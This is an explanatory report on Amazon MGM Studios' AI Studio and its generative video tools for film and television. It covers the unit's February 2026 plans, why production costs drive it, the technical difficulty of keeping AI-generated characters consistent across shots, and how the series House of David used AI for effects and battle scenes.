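# Amazon MGM Studios' AI Studio and its generative AI tools for film and television

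## What is Amazon MGM's AI Studio, and what did it announce in February 2026?

AI Studio is a small unit inside Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television company. It builds generative AI production software for professional filmmakers. Generative AI systems are trained on large numbers of existing examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. Albert Cheng, a long-serving Amazon television executive, runs the unit. In February 2026 he announced that outside filmmakers would start testing the tools in March and that Amazon expected to have results to share by May.

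The AI Studio's parent company, Amazon MGM Studios, began in 2010 as Amazon Studios. Amazon bought Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), an old Hollywood studio, in 2022 and gave the merged business its present name the following year. The company makes films for cinemas and streaming, and series mainly for Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video. PPC Land, a site about the advertising business, put Prime Video's audience at 315 million viewers in February 2026. Amazon MGM Studios also makes series for competitors, including *Wednesday* for Netflix and *The Handmaid's Tale* for Hulu (Amazon, 2026).

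### The unit and its people

Cheng spent 15 years at Disney. CAPE's *Albert Cheng* says his teams there put television episodes on iTunes in 2005 and launched the first streaming service of an American network a year later. He joined Amazon Studios as chief operating officer in 2015 and rose to run Prime Video in the United States. In late August 2025 Mike Hopkins, who heads both Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, moved him to a new job, in which his unit would make tools and use them to make programmes. Hopkins's memo to staff, quoted by IBC, put Cheng in charge of investment in "new tools for our creative partners". TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising* quotes the memo as saying he would also "lead content creation" alongside the studio's technology team.

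Its first named managers came from elsewhere in Amazon. Walsh (2025), in *Amazon bolsters AI Studios division*, reported four appointments on 10 November, and TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* gave the appointees' backgrounds. Matt Newman, who took over live action, had commissioned sports documentaries and, before that, co-headed films. Ken Nakada, the creative executive under him, had led the company's virtual production, in which actors perform in front of large LED screens that show the setting. Jessica Fan became head of animation, and June Lee became head of business development and operations.

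Accounts of when the unit started differ by a couple of months, probably because Cheng got the job in August and a staff in the autumn. Reuters and the British trade paper Broadcast give August 2025. Cheng said "last fall" in a June 2026 interview, *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, and the interviewer, Masunaga, put the start eight months earlier, in about October. The unit's name also varies, with Cheng's title and the November appointments using the plural, "AI Studios".

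### The February announcement

Cheng described his plans in an interview with Reuters, whose report of 4 February 2026 Interaksyon republished in full as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). The March trial was to be a closed beta, in which only invited "industry partners" would test the unfinished software. Cheng described the unit as a startup that follows Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's "two pizza" rule that a team should be small enough to feed with two pizzas. Most of its members were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller group on the creative and business side.

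That creative side was growing. Broadcast's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year* reported that the unit was advertising that month for creative executives to supervise live-action projects made with generative AI, at salaries of up to $183,900. Candidates needed at least five years' experience as a creative executive and "advanced mastery" of the new techniques.

Three outside partners were already working with the unit to explore the tools and how to use them. They were Robert Stromberg, with his company Secret City; Kunal Nayyar, an actor in the comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, with Good Karma Productions; and Colin Brady, an animator who had worked at Pixar and the effects company Industrial Light & Magic. Reuters lists Stromberg as a producer, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s AI Push Moves into Hollywood’s Production Pipeline* correctly calls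 him the director of *Maleficent*, Disney's 2014 fantasy film. The unit also cited *House of David*, a biblical series on Prime Video that had already mixed AI-generated images with live action, as a sign of what it had in mind.

Reuters did not report the number of testers, and Cheng did not say what would count as a good result in May. When he spoke, Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October.

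### Where AI could enter the making of a series

A scripted series goes through four stages. In development, writers and producers turn an idea into scripts and a pitch, and the studio decides whether to pay for the show. At this stage, a text generator could compare drafts, and an image generator could show executives what an invented world might look like.

Pre-production runs from that decision to the first day of filming. Producers cast the parts, set the budget and schedule, and find locations, while designers plan sets and costumes. The director breaks each scene into shots, which are unbroken pieces of footage between two cuts. Artists traditionally draw these shots as storyboards. AI can turn the drawings, or a page of script, into a rough moving version of the scene, so the director can try out camera positions cheaply. According to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure,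 not replacement* (2026), Amazon was already using AI to map scenes before filming.

During the shoot, a crew still has to film any real actors, but AI can supply some of their surroundings and so reduce what the crew has to build or travel to. Cheng told Axios that a crew can now film something and see "near-final visuals the same day". This would help a director, who could repeat a shot that does not work while the actors and the set are still there. Under the older method, the finished image might arrive months later.

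In post-production, editors assemble the footage and specialists add sound, music and visual effects (VFX), which are images made or altered during or after filming, traditionally by teams of digital artists. This is the most obvious place for generative tools, since much of the work is making images that no camera recorded, such as a longer city wall or a bigger army. In an animated series, artists make every image, so a generator could in principle do a much larger share of the work.

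Amazon MGM Studios advertised for an executive to spread AI tools through creative development, physical production (the running of the shoot), production finance, post-production, VFX and music. The consultants interviewed in McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm* argue that changing the entire process in this way will matter more than the generated scenes that get most of the attention.

### Video models and language models

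Reuters wrote that Amazon planned to work with "multiple large language model providers" to give filmmakers more options before and after the shoot. Taken literally, that is an odd description of tools that make pictures, because a large language model generates text. Such a model can also plan a task and operate other programs, since much software accepts written commands. It could read a script, list the shots the script calls for and write the instructions for each one, but the footage would come from a video model, which generates moving images from text, still pictures or other footage.

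Project Nara, the platform that Amazon showed in May, contains both language models and video models. Blex Media describes it as combining video models from outside suppliers with models that Amazon trained on its own films and series, and adding "AI production agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks and are usually built around a language model. The February phrase therefore probably means that Amazon would buy various kinds of AI models from several companies. The slip is easy to make because some companies, such as Google, sell both language and video models, and some newer systems handle text, images and sound together. Such systems are called "multimodal", the term that a recruitment notice from Amazon MGM Studios uses for AI Studio's own tools.

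### Why Amazon wants cheaper production

Shows have become so expensive, Cheng told Reuters, that it is hard to make more of them and "it really is hard to take great risk". A studio with a fixed budget can afford only a few, and each failure uses up a large part of the year's money, which favours familiar titles over strange ones. In the interview with Masunaga, he added that Prime Video needs more original programmes to keep its audience watching, and that the aim is to make more of them with the money it already spends.

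Amazon's own film figures fit this account. Amazon expects to have released 133 films between 2022 and 2026 at a production cost of $5.22 billion. In the five years before the merger, Amazon and MGM together released 122 films for $2.6 billion. Amazon presents the doubled spending as investment in cast and crew, but the number of films rose by only 9%, so the average cost of a film went from about $21 million to about $39 million. Inflation and a different mix of films must account for some of that increase.

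Some series have cost even more. Amazon's *Fallout* cost $19.1 million an episode and the second season of Apple's *Severance* cost $20 million an episode, according to loveMONEY's *The 26 most expensive TV shows of all time*. Disney's Star Wars series *Andor* cost $650 million over two seasons, or about $20 million an episode after tax incentives, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Streaming is dead*. The highest figures are press reports and rumours. SlashFilm's *Stranger Things Season 5's Rumored Budget Is One Of The Highest Ever* gives per-episode figures of $50 to $60 million for the last season of that Netflix series and $58 million for the first season of Amazon's *The Lord of the Rings: The Rings of Power*. Amazon had also paid $250 million for the television rights to Tolkien's story (The Ringer, 2025).

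Cheng also complained that production takes too long. At NATPE, a television trade conference, he said that big shows like *Fallout* take 24 months to produce and lose much of their audience in the meantime, a gap he called "just not economically viable", according to Broadcast. Research by Ampere Analysis, reported by The Desk (2026), found that the average wait between seasons of scripted streaming originals rose from a year in 2020 to 21 months in 2025. In the same research, 54% of American respondents said they might cancel a service they do not use often.

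It is less clear that AI is the remedy for high budgets. Studios have already begun to cut them by choosing cheaper stories. HBO Max's hospital drama *The Pitt* costs $4 to $5 million an episode, about a quarter of the price of *Fallout*, and The Ankler credits it with inspiring a new wave of shows on the same model. Stat Significant's *Is TV's Big-Budget Era Over?* (2026), a survey of the most expensive seasons ever made, found that their number fell sharply in 2025. Some expenses also have nothing to do with creating images. Fortune (2025) described streaming companies that sometimes paid ten times what they needed to in order to win a project, and the industry veterans it consulted thought AI would help with efficiency but leave the main cost pressures in place. loveMONEY attributes the cost of *Severance* to stars' salaries, overruns from the Hollywood strikes and elaborate sets, of which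 AI could generate only the sets.

### The "last mile" and the promises

Cheng borrowed the term "last mile" from the delivery business, where it means a parcel's final leg from the depot to the customer's door, to describe the gap between consumer AI products and the fine control a director needs. A consumer video generator may produce a striking clip from a typed sentence, but if a director asks for the same clip with only the camera a little lower, it may well return a different room with a different face in it. At NATPE, Cheng took the speed of AI more or less for granted and said the challenge was to work out "how we provide the creator with the control".

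He and Amazon made several commitments in February that the unit's later work can be checked against:

- Characters will look more consistent from one shot to the next. This is the most technical of the promises and the easiest for a viewer to judge.
- The tools will connect to the software that professionals already use. Reuters named no programs, but Blex Media's later list for Project Nara includes Maya and Blender, for building and animating three-dimensional figures; Nuke, for layering separate images into one; the Unreal game engine; and Adobe's suite.
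- Filmmakers will have a choice of AI models from more than one supplier.
- Amazon will protect intellectual property, and will keep what filmmakers create with the tools from being absorbed into other AI models. The worry is that a supplier could train its next product on the designs of an unreleased film.
- Writers, directors, actors and character designers will take part at every stage. In March Cheng told Axios that Amazon would "always use human writers, actors, directors", and he gave copyright protection as part of the reason.

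The promise about people is the hardest to hold anyone to because it contains no numbers. A production could keep it with one animator or two hundred. Cheng also spoke at NATPE of "not wanting the audience to know there is a difference" in programmes made this way, according to Broadcast's report of the session.

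## Why is it hard to keep a character the same from one AI-generated shot to the next?

A video model builds each clip from random noise, and a written description leaves much of a person's appearance unspecified, so two clips made from the same description will almost never show the same face. This matters little in a single ten-second clip, but a series cuts back to its characters hundreds of times an episode, and the audience has to recognise them each time. Without a workaround, a studio could use generated people in crowds but hardly in leading roles.

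### How a video model makes a clip

Most current video models work in broadly the same way, and the makers of open models publish the details. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes a fairly small open model with 8.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The model works on a compressed version of the video. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels, with one extra frame at the start, has 121 frames and about 335 million colour values. A separate network, the encoder, shrinks the height and width 16 times and the length four times, and stores 32 numbers for each remaining position. The result, called a latent, is a grid of 31 × 45 × 80 positions holding 3.6 million numbers, about 94 times fewer than the original. Each position covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a distant face 64 pixels high and 48 wide gets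 only 12 positions at each time step. A second network, the decoder, turns a latent back into frames, with some loss of fine detail.

To train the model, engineers take the latent of a real clip, z₀, and mix it with random noise, ε. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the proportion:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the clip is intact, and at t = 1 only noise is left. The network receives the mixture of clip and noise, the value of t and a description of the clip, and has to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. Engineers call this method flow matching. *PostCam* (2025), a paper on moving the camera in existing footage, gives the formula for Alibaba's open model Wan2.1, and *FrameForge* (2026) describes the same kind of training for Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. Tencent trained its model this way on about 800 million clips.

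To make a new clip, the software runs the process backwards. It fills the grid with random numbers, gets the direction towards noise from the network, and takes a small step the opposite way:

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ · (predicted direction)

Then it repeats the prediction from the new position. With 50 equal steps, Δ is 0.02. Vague shapes form in the early steps, and details such as eyelashes form in the late ones. After the last step, the decoder produces the frames. Tencent's team found that 50 steps took 28 seconds for a five-second 720p clip on eight Nvidia H800 data-centre chips.

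The prompt influences every step. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and an operation called attention lets every position in the grid draw on those numbers and on all the other positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Attention between positions also keeps a face steady from the first frame of a clip to the last. A picture can guide the process too. HunyuanVideo 1.5 attaches the picture's latent to the noisy grid to preserve detail and adds a summary of the picture's content alongside the text.

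### Why two runs give two faces

A prompt might ask for a fisherwoman of about forty with red hair and a grey wool coat, a description that fits millions of faces. A trained model can produce many plausible clips for each prompt, and the random numbers in the starting grid determine which one it produces. A second run starts from different numbers, so it produces a different woman who fits the description just as well.

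A user can save the starting numbers and normally reproduce the same clip by reusing them with the same prompt and settings. But a director needs a different shot of the same character, and when the prompt changes from "wide shot" to "close-up", the face has to form in another part of the grid, from different noise and under different instructions.

A longer description reduces the variation between shots but doesn't eliminate it, because words can't fix details as exact as the distance between two eyes. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MVAgent* with a story set in a shop. They kept the video model, the story and the camera positions fixed and repeated the descriptions for every shot. The customer's appearance still changed, and so did the arrangement of the counter, the freezer and the doors. Separate requests to a generator, they write, "share no internal state", so the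 details of a face generated in the first run don't carry over to the second.

The usual way of preparing training data adds to the difficulty. Tencent's team cut more than 10 million hours of video into clips of 2 to 10 seconds at scene boundaries, then discarded any that still contained a transition. Clips prepared this way almost never show the same person on both sides of a cut. In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) see this as the reason older models often turn a script with several shots into one unbroken take.

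These errors are also easy to miss during production, because no single shot looks wrong. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) compared storyboards that two image models drew from the same character sheets. Every picture in the worse storyboard was acceptable on its own, and shot 7 looked wrong only when compared with shot 5. According to *GroundShot* (2026), viewers compare each later appearance of a character with the first clear one, and small deviations can add up over more shots.

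### The main remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give the model a picture of the character. This needs no extra training and works for a character who exists only as a drawing. *Vorch-Director* (2026) describes how the open model LTX-2 adds the reference picture to the grid as extra positions that contain no noise. Attention can then carry features from the finished face to the one being generated. *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) presents a commercial model that accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips with a request.

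A reference picture shows a face from one side, with one expression and in one light, so the model has to invent the rest. *ARGUS* (2026) built a test from hard cases, including heads turned far to the side, small faces, and faces hidden in the first frame. Some earlier methods let the profile drift or smoothed away facial features, and others gave the character the stiff expression of the reference photograph. ARGUS uses several views of the same face, but extra pictures can cause other problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Gloria* that the model may copy a reference too literally and that several references may conflict. ByteDance also acknowledges that Seedance 2.0 has room to improve when a shot contains several subjects.

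Some systems instead use the picture to generate a matching first frame for each shot, which they then animate. *Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out that this guarantees consistency only between the first frames. Once the character turns around, the model has to generate details that the first frame didn't show, and these can differ from shot to shot.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Engineers continue the training on a small set of pictures or clips of one character, usually with a made-up name in the descriptions, until a prompt with that name produces that face. Retraining all 8.3 billion parameters would be slow and would leave the studio with a full-size copy of the model for every character. The common shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. Where the model used a table of weights W, it now uses

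W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. HunyuanVideo 1.5 has an internal width of 2,048, so an attention table W of 2,048 × 2,048 holds 4,194,304 weights. If the engineers choose a rank of 16, B measures 2,048 × 16 and A measures 16 × 2,048. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1.6% as many as W. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the computer can add the two, but BA can change W in only 16 independent directions. Correcting four such tables in each of the model's 54 blocks takes 4 × 54 × 65,536, or about 14.2 million numbers. That is 0.17% of the model, and at two bytes a number it fits in a 28-megabyte file. Kong and colleagues used the same technique on a language model in their system. Their correction started at zero, so training began from the unchanged model, and switching the correction off restored that model.

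The file is small, but someone has to make the training pictures. For an invented character, either an artist draws them or someone generates many images and sorts them carefully. If every picture shows the grey coat, the model is likely to learn it as part of the character and may show the fisherwoman wearing it even in a wedding scene. Two characters in one shot need two corrections to the same weights, and both corrections affect the whole picture, so one character's features can appear on the other. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, which the owners of closed commercial models do not usually provide.

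Software can also generate several shots in a single run. The grid then holds the whole sequence, and attention links the face in the close-up to the face in the wide shot just as it links neighbouring frames. But longer clips take much more computing time, because attention compares every position with every other, so doubling a clip's length quadruples the number of comparisons. When Tencent's team went from 121 frames to 241, the time to generate a clip rose from 28 seconds to 97. A shortcut that skips the less relevant comparisons cut it to 58. Seedance 2.0 generates at most 15 seconds per run, so a two-minute scene would need at least eight runs, and the character would have to be kept the same from each run to the next.

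Memory systems try to keep characters consistent between shots by storing pictures of each character and retrieving them for later shots. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EntityBench*, tested this over long gaps between appearances. They wrote scripts for 140 episodes with 2,491 shots, based on existing screen stories, and listed which characters, objects and places had to appear in each shot. The longest episodes had 50 shots, and a character could be absent for up to 48 of them. They tested four systems. HoloCine and CineTrans generate the shots together, StoryMem retrieves earlier key frames, and the team's own EntityMem makes and checks a portrait of every character before generating any video.

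A language model that can read images then rated how similar each character looked from shot to shot. For appearances one or two shots apart, HoloCine scored 0.765 out of 1 and EntityMem 0.744. For appearances 11 to 20 shots apart, HoloCine's score fell to 0.420 and EntityMem's to 0.669. HoloCine's lower score is based on only 15 pairs of images, so it is imprecise, but a drop like this would be expected from a system without a lasting record of each character.

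EntityMem did worse than StoryMem on objects, which He and colleagues attribute partly to the "sticker look" of things that their software draws separately and pastes into the scene. A memory can also preserve mistakes, because a distorted face from an early shot may become the reference for later ones. EntityMem makes its portraits in advance to avoid this. *GroundShot* takes its references from finished shots and checks them before storing them.

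The remaining approach supplies the movement, and sometimes the shape, from outside the video model. Software extracts a skeleton, the positions of the facial features or a depth map from each frame of an actor's performance, and the video model receives this data along with a picture of the character. Alternatively, an animator poses a plain 3D figure in Maya or Blender, and the video model adds the skin, cloth and light. The figure keeps its proportions from shot to shot, so the video model has much less to fill in.

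This method still requires much of the traditional work, since somebody has to give the performance or build and animate the figure. The face still needs a reference picture or a fine-tuned model, and the actor's features may show through if they differ from the character's. A production that films an actor and keeps the recorded face avoids the problem for that face, but it still has to keep the generated costumes and surroundings the same from shot to shot.

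### Measuring consistency

To compare two faces, researchers usually run them through a face-recognition network. It converts each face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and photographs of the same person should give lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, and a character's were (2, 2, 1) in the first shot, (2, 1, 2) in the second and (−1, 2, 2) in the third. Each vector has length 3, so the score for a pair is their dot product divided by 9. The first two shots score (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89. The third scores 4/9, or 0.44, against either of the others, and the average of the three pairs is 0.59. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) adds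 a match rate, the share of outputs that reach a chosen threshold. In this example, one of the three pairs matches at a threshold of 0.5, and all three match at 0.4.

The score would stay close to 0.89 even if the woman's coat changed from red in the first shot to blue in the second, her fishing knife disappeared, and the light changed from noon to dusk. This is because the network processes only the face and is designed to disregard lighting. A script supervisor, whose job on a film set is to catch such errors, would stop the shoot over these changes.

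Face similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a reference point. Huang and colleagues found that videos whose faces human raters considered fully consistent had an average raw similarity of only about 0.52, because pose and image quality also change the embedding. This is why *Vera* (2026), a method for generating video from pictures of a person, could score only 0.571 and still have the best face similarity in its comparison.

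Embeddings of the whole image capture the costume and the set, but they combine everything in the picture into one representation. *ViMax* (2026) uses them to compare every pair of shots in a story. Because shots in different places should look different, even a flawless film would score well below 1. Kong and colleagues raised the overall score of Google's Veo 3.1 on this test from 0.50 to 0.57 by supplying carefully chosen references. Human raters found their version more consistent across scenes in 79% of comparisons, despite the small gain in score.

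Shots can also score high on image similarity without keeping the character the same. In one episode of *EntityBench*, about a blonde girl in a coat with a fur collar, EntityMem and StoryMem had almost equal image similarity, 0.883 and 0.875. The language model used as a judge accepted 71% of EntityMem's pairs as the same character and none of StoryMem's. He and colleagues explain that bland, generic faces resemble one another without resembling the girl in the script. They chose this example, and it favors their own system. Across the whole benchmark, among characters that had passed a first check against their descriptions, the judge accepted slightly more pairs from StoryMem than from EntityMem, 72% against 68%. EntityMem led overall because its characters passed that first check about twice as often.

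Better tests score different visual features separately. *MBench* (2026) measures the face separately from clothing, hairstyle and accessories. It compares each face with the average of all the faces in the video, because comparing only neighbouring frames would miss a gradual change. Huang and colleagues use an image-reading language model to rate people and objects from 1 to 5 for consistency in shape, colour, materials and clothing, and another rating covers the background. They tell the model to ignore differences in lighting, so a scene that jumps from noon to dusk can still get the top score.

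Researchers still judge these scores by how well they match human ratings. In Huang and colleagues' test, five raters watched 780 of the videos. On a scale where 1 means that the software and the raters ranked the videos in the same order and 0 means no relation, the face score reached 0.63, the score for people and objects 0.46, and the background score 0.39. The software is therefore fairly useful for comparing models but unreliable for judging whether a particular shot is usable.

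The test by Huang and colleagues, from November 2026, is among the most recent. They gave 14 video systems up to 300 scripts of two to six shots, specifying the timing, camera and content of each shot, and the systems produced 3,950 videos. The table shows results for six of the systems on four- and eight-second clips. All figures are out of 100, and the researchers stretched the face similarity scores to make them easier to compare with the others.

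| System | Videos with a comparable face | Face consistency in those videos | Camera control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 93.8 | 78.3 | 58.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 96.3 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| Kling 3.0 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 39.5 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 87.7 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| Wan2.2 | 32.1 | 74.5 | 31.4 |

Wan2.2, an older open model, seems to come close to Seedance 2.0 on faces, but only a third of its videos had a face to compare. The ranking by visual appeal had almost no relation to the overall ranking. The systems worked from text alone and on very short sequences. A studio with good reference pictures should do better than these figures within a scene, but it also has to keep a face the same for an entire season.

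### What else a director needs

The last column of the table scores camera requests. Among the shots that the systems did produce, Huang and colleagues scored requests for an eye-level view at 76 out of 100 and requests for a still camera at 74. Tracking shots, in which the camera travels with the subject, scored 27, and shots with a tilted camera scored 14. When a request failed, the systems usually produced a static camera, a wider frame or an eye-level view, which are the most common choices in ordinary footage. Similarly, they replaced 46% of the requested dissolves, in which one image fades into the next, with plain cuts. Research such as *PostCam* offers another way to get the right angle, by regenerating an existing video from a new viewpoint.

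Directors also ask for small changes. If a shot is right except for the colour of a cup, only the cup should change, but running the model again with a new prompt rebuilds the entire picture. The usual solution is a mask, which marks where the software should generate and where it should keep the original. In a model like Tencent's, the grid has patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the edge of the mask is coarse. The cup's shadow and reflection also lie outside the mask. Even the protected area passes through the encoder and decoder, which alter it slightly, so an effects artist may have to paste the original pixels back. ByteDance measures how well an edit preserves the rest of a picture, and it lists complex edits among the tasks on which Seedance 2.0 still needs to improve.

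Effects artists normally avoid such trouble by working in layers. The actor, the smoke and the city each have their own layer, with a transparency value for every pixel, so an artist can darken the city without changing the actor. Video models generally produce a single flat image with no transparency values, so the artist has to cut the actor out of it, which is slow around hair and slower around smoke or glass. *LayerT2V* (2025) is one attempt to generate separate layers from the start.

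The picture also needs a high enough resolution. At its release in early 2026, Seedance 2.0 produced video at 480p and 720p. A 4K television picture has nine times as many pixels as 720p. Tencent's model has a second network that enlarges the result to 1080p, which has a quarter of the pixels of 4K. Such a network has to generate fine details, such as pores and the weave of cloth, and these may differ in the next shot. Ordinary viewers may not mind lower resolution much. On Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous clips, Seedance 2.0 at 720p ranked ahead of Veo 3.1 at 1080p in April 2026. Flaws are easier to see on a cinema screen, however, and a distributor may reject a film that doesn't meet its technical specification.

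Low colour depth is harder to notice until somebody edits the picture. An ordinary video file uses 8 bits for each colour, which allows 256 levels from dark to bright. That is enough for watching, but when a colourist brightens a dark evening sky, the few levels in it spread apart and the sky breaks into bands. High-dynamic-range television needs at least 10 bits, or 1,024 levels, and effects departments commonly work with 16. Saving an 8-bit clip in a 16-bit file gives later edits more levels to use, but it does not restore the missing ones.

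Finally, artists must be able to open and edit the material in the programs they use. Nuke can import a finished clip, but artists prefer a sequence of high-quality frames with separate layers, masks and distance information. Maya and Blender work with 3D objects, skeletons and cameras, and a generated clip contains none of these. To add a 3D ship to a generated harbour, an artist must first work out where the imaginary camera was and how it moved, and small perspective errors in the clip may make an exact match impossible. The value of Project Nara's links to these programs therefore depends on whether they pass on layers, cameras and 3D objects, or only a finished clip.

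## How did House of David use generative AI?

*House of David*, the series that AI Studio cites as its example, filmed actors for its characters, which avoided the hardest problem with generated ones. It used AI to create much of what surrounded the actors: a mythical landscape in season 1, and armies, horses and settings in season 2.

The series follows David from shepherd to king of Israel. Wonder Project, a small company that makes programmes for religious and family audiences, created it. Jon Erwin, a director of Christian films such as *Jesus Revolution*, founded the company in 2023 with Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten, a former executive at YouTube and Netflix, according to Christianity Today's *Amazon’s New Streaming Channel Has Both ‘House of David’ and ‘Sherlock’* (2025). Erwin and Jon Gunn run the series and produce it with Amazon MGM Studios. Erwin says he was advised to find a smaller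 idea when he first pitched it, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article from May 2026.

Season 1 came out between late February and early April 2025. Its eight episodes cover just three chapters of the Bible and end with David's defeat of Goliath (Christianity Today, *How Biblically Accurate Is ‘House of David’?*, 2025). Most of the production was conventional. The crew filmed in Greece on a "sprawling set" (The Christian Post, *‘House of David’ clip reveals epic battle scene between David and Goliath*), and Erwin thanked nearly 700 people for their work on the show.

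### Goliath's origin story

The main AI sequence, in episode 6, "Giants Awakened", shows a supernatural origin for Goliath, with winged angels, dark skies, rain and mountains. In an interview that Runway published to promote its AI video tools, Erwin said the sequence combined everything difficult in visual effects. Artists would normally build each angel as a 3D model, give it a movable skeleton, arrange the feathers on its wings and simulate the rain and smoke around it. Erwin said that building the models alone "would have taken forever".

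The production first used AI for planning. Erwin's production designer was already using image generators, and Erwin tried them himself and began making previs, rough versions of scenes that show a crew what the director wants. Productions normally discard previs, and the effects artists start from scratch. Erwin thought some of the AI-generated images were good enough to enlarge and finish for the screen.

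mxdwn, summarising an interview that Erwin gave to Variety, lists five AI tools and four traditional programs. What mattered, Erwin said, was "how you stack tools together". The function of each program suggests roughly this order, though the artists must have gone back and forth between the steps:

1. Actors perform in front of a green screen. Because the background is a single colour, software can remove it and leave the actor on a separate layer.
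2. Midjourney, an image generator, makes stills of the setting or of a winged figure from a written prompt, sometimes with a picture as a guide. An artist can compare dozens of versions and repair the best one in Photoshop.
3. Magnific enlarges the chosen still and generates fine detail that the original lacked, such as the texture of rock or feathers.
4. Runway or Kling, both video generators, can start from the still and produce a few seconds of movement.
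5. Topaz enlarges the moving clip to the resolution that a finished programme needs.
6. In Nuke and After Effects, artists place the actor over the generated clip, match the colours and blur, and add rain or smoke in front.

Unreal Engine helps when a scene needs real geometry. If the camera moves past a boulder, for example, a 3D model already includes the boulder's far side, while a video generator has to generate it.

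Starting from stills lets the director settle the look of a shot before anyone animates it. Erwin said the hard part of the sequence was keeping characters and settings consistent from shot to shot. Filming real actors helped keep the faces consistent but didn't help with the mountains or the wings.

Erwin was most surprised by the water, rain, smoke and wind, which he thought were better than those from any effects software he had used. Traditional software calculates how smoke moves from settings such as wind speed, so an artist can change one setting and run the calculation again. A video model has learned from footage what smoke usually looks like, so it can produce very natural smoke, but it has no wind speed setting for an artist to change.

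Erwin said the team finished the sequence in a couple of weeks and that traditional methods would have taken four or five months. Runway claims on its page that "5 months" were saved, which is more than the difference between his two figures. His estimate for the traditional method is an informed guess, since nobody made the sequence that way.

These shots were a small part of the season. Only 73 of 850 effects shots (8.6%) used AI, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a course page from Canada's Allard School of Law that takes its numbers from a video by Erwin. If the AI shots lasted four seconds on average, which is only an assumption, they would fill just under five of the season's 432 minutes, or about 1% of its running time.

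### The battles of season 2

Season 2 needed far more fighting, and its first episode is largely one long battle. In TV Insider's *‘House of David’*, Gunn says he had never filmed that kind of battle before the series, but that he and Erwin learned a lot from working with their stunt and camera teams on season 1. Erwin wanted armies on the scale of the Bible, which he says puts 100,000 people on each side. He told Wired that he didn't have the budget to stage such scenes physically, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*. Jeff Thomas, one of the season's directors, put the cost at under $5 million an episode.

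The team used about 30 tools for pictures and sound, including traditional software, according to the Miami Herald. Erwin told Wired that 10 to 15 of them formed the core. These were image generators, video generators and programs that raise the resolution.

The fullest description of the opening battle comes from a panel at an Amazon Web Services event in October 2025, with Erwin and Chris Del Conte, whom Startup Grind's *Culver Cup* lists as a director of visual effects and innovation technology at Amazon MGM Studios. Joey Daoud, who was in the audience, recounted the panel in *Adobe Acquires Invoke.ai + Launches Custom Model Service*, an episode of his film technology podcast, Denoised. Some shots were entirely generated, some showed real actors in front of generated backgrounds on an LED wall, and others were ordinary footage to which artists had added AI elements, including horses. The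 editors cut all three kinds together.

*Top 5 in Tech*, from Daoud's newsletter VP Land, compares the AI work to a "digital second unit". On a large production, the second unit is a smaller crew that films landscapes, crowds and close-ups of hooves or weapons while the main crew works with the leading actors. Generated footage suits these shots because they are short and seldom show a face the audience has to recognise.

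### From live footage to finished shot

Erwin compares his method to puppetry, with the real actor and camera as the hand and the digital world as the puppet. Published accounts describe the tools and methods in enough detail to reconstruct how a typical battle shot would be made.

Suppose David, played by Michael Iskander, walks out in front of an army of thousands, but the production has only a few dozen actors to play the soldiers. The crew films Iskander and these actors first. This footage determines the performance, the lens, the camera height and the direction of the sunlight, which are hard to control with a text prompt.

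An artist then takes a frame from the footage and uses an image generator to extend it, filling the valley with soldiers and tents. The team could draw on season 1 to get the soldiers' armour and the stone of the hills right. Vu Technologies (2025), which supplied the LED walls, says the production generated new material from reference photographs of that season.

Next, a video model animates the extended frame so that the ranks advance and dust drifts across the field. Vu says Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, a mid-2024 model, turned the stills into video.

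Iskander has to stay exactly as the camera recorded him. Without a green screen, an artist must trace his outline throughout the shot (rotoscoping) and place him over the generated valley. A layer of dust in front of his legs helps hide the join. If the real camera moved, the valley has to move at a matching speed, so a still or slow camera makes the work much easier. Finally, artists enlarge the image, match the colours and add the same grain to every part of it.

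With the LED wall, the team instead makes the valley first and shows it on the wall, so the camera records the actor and background together. Nobody has to trace the actor's outline, and light from the wall falls on the actor's armour as it would outdoors. But the director has to choose the background before filming, and the camera records any mistakes in it along with the performance.

Del Conte said at the panel that a traditional Unreal Engine environment for an LED wall takes 10 to 12 weeks to build. The *House of David* team built only the basic structure, in about a week, and made it look real with style transfer, in which an AI model repaints a picture but keeps its layout. Erwin would also generate backgrounds in the morning and film in front of them that day or the next.

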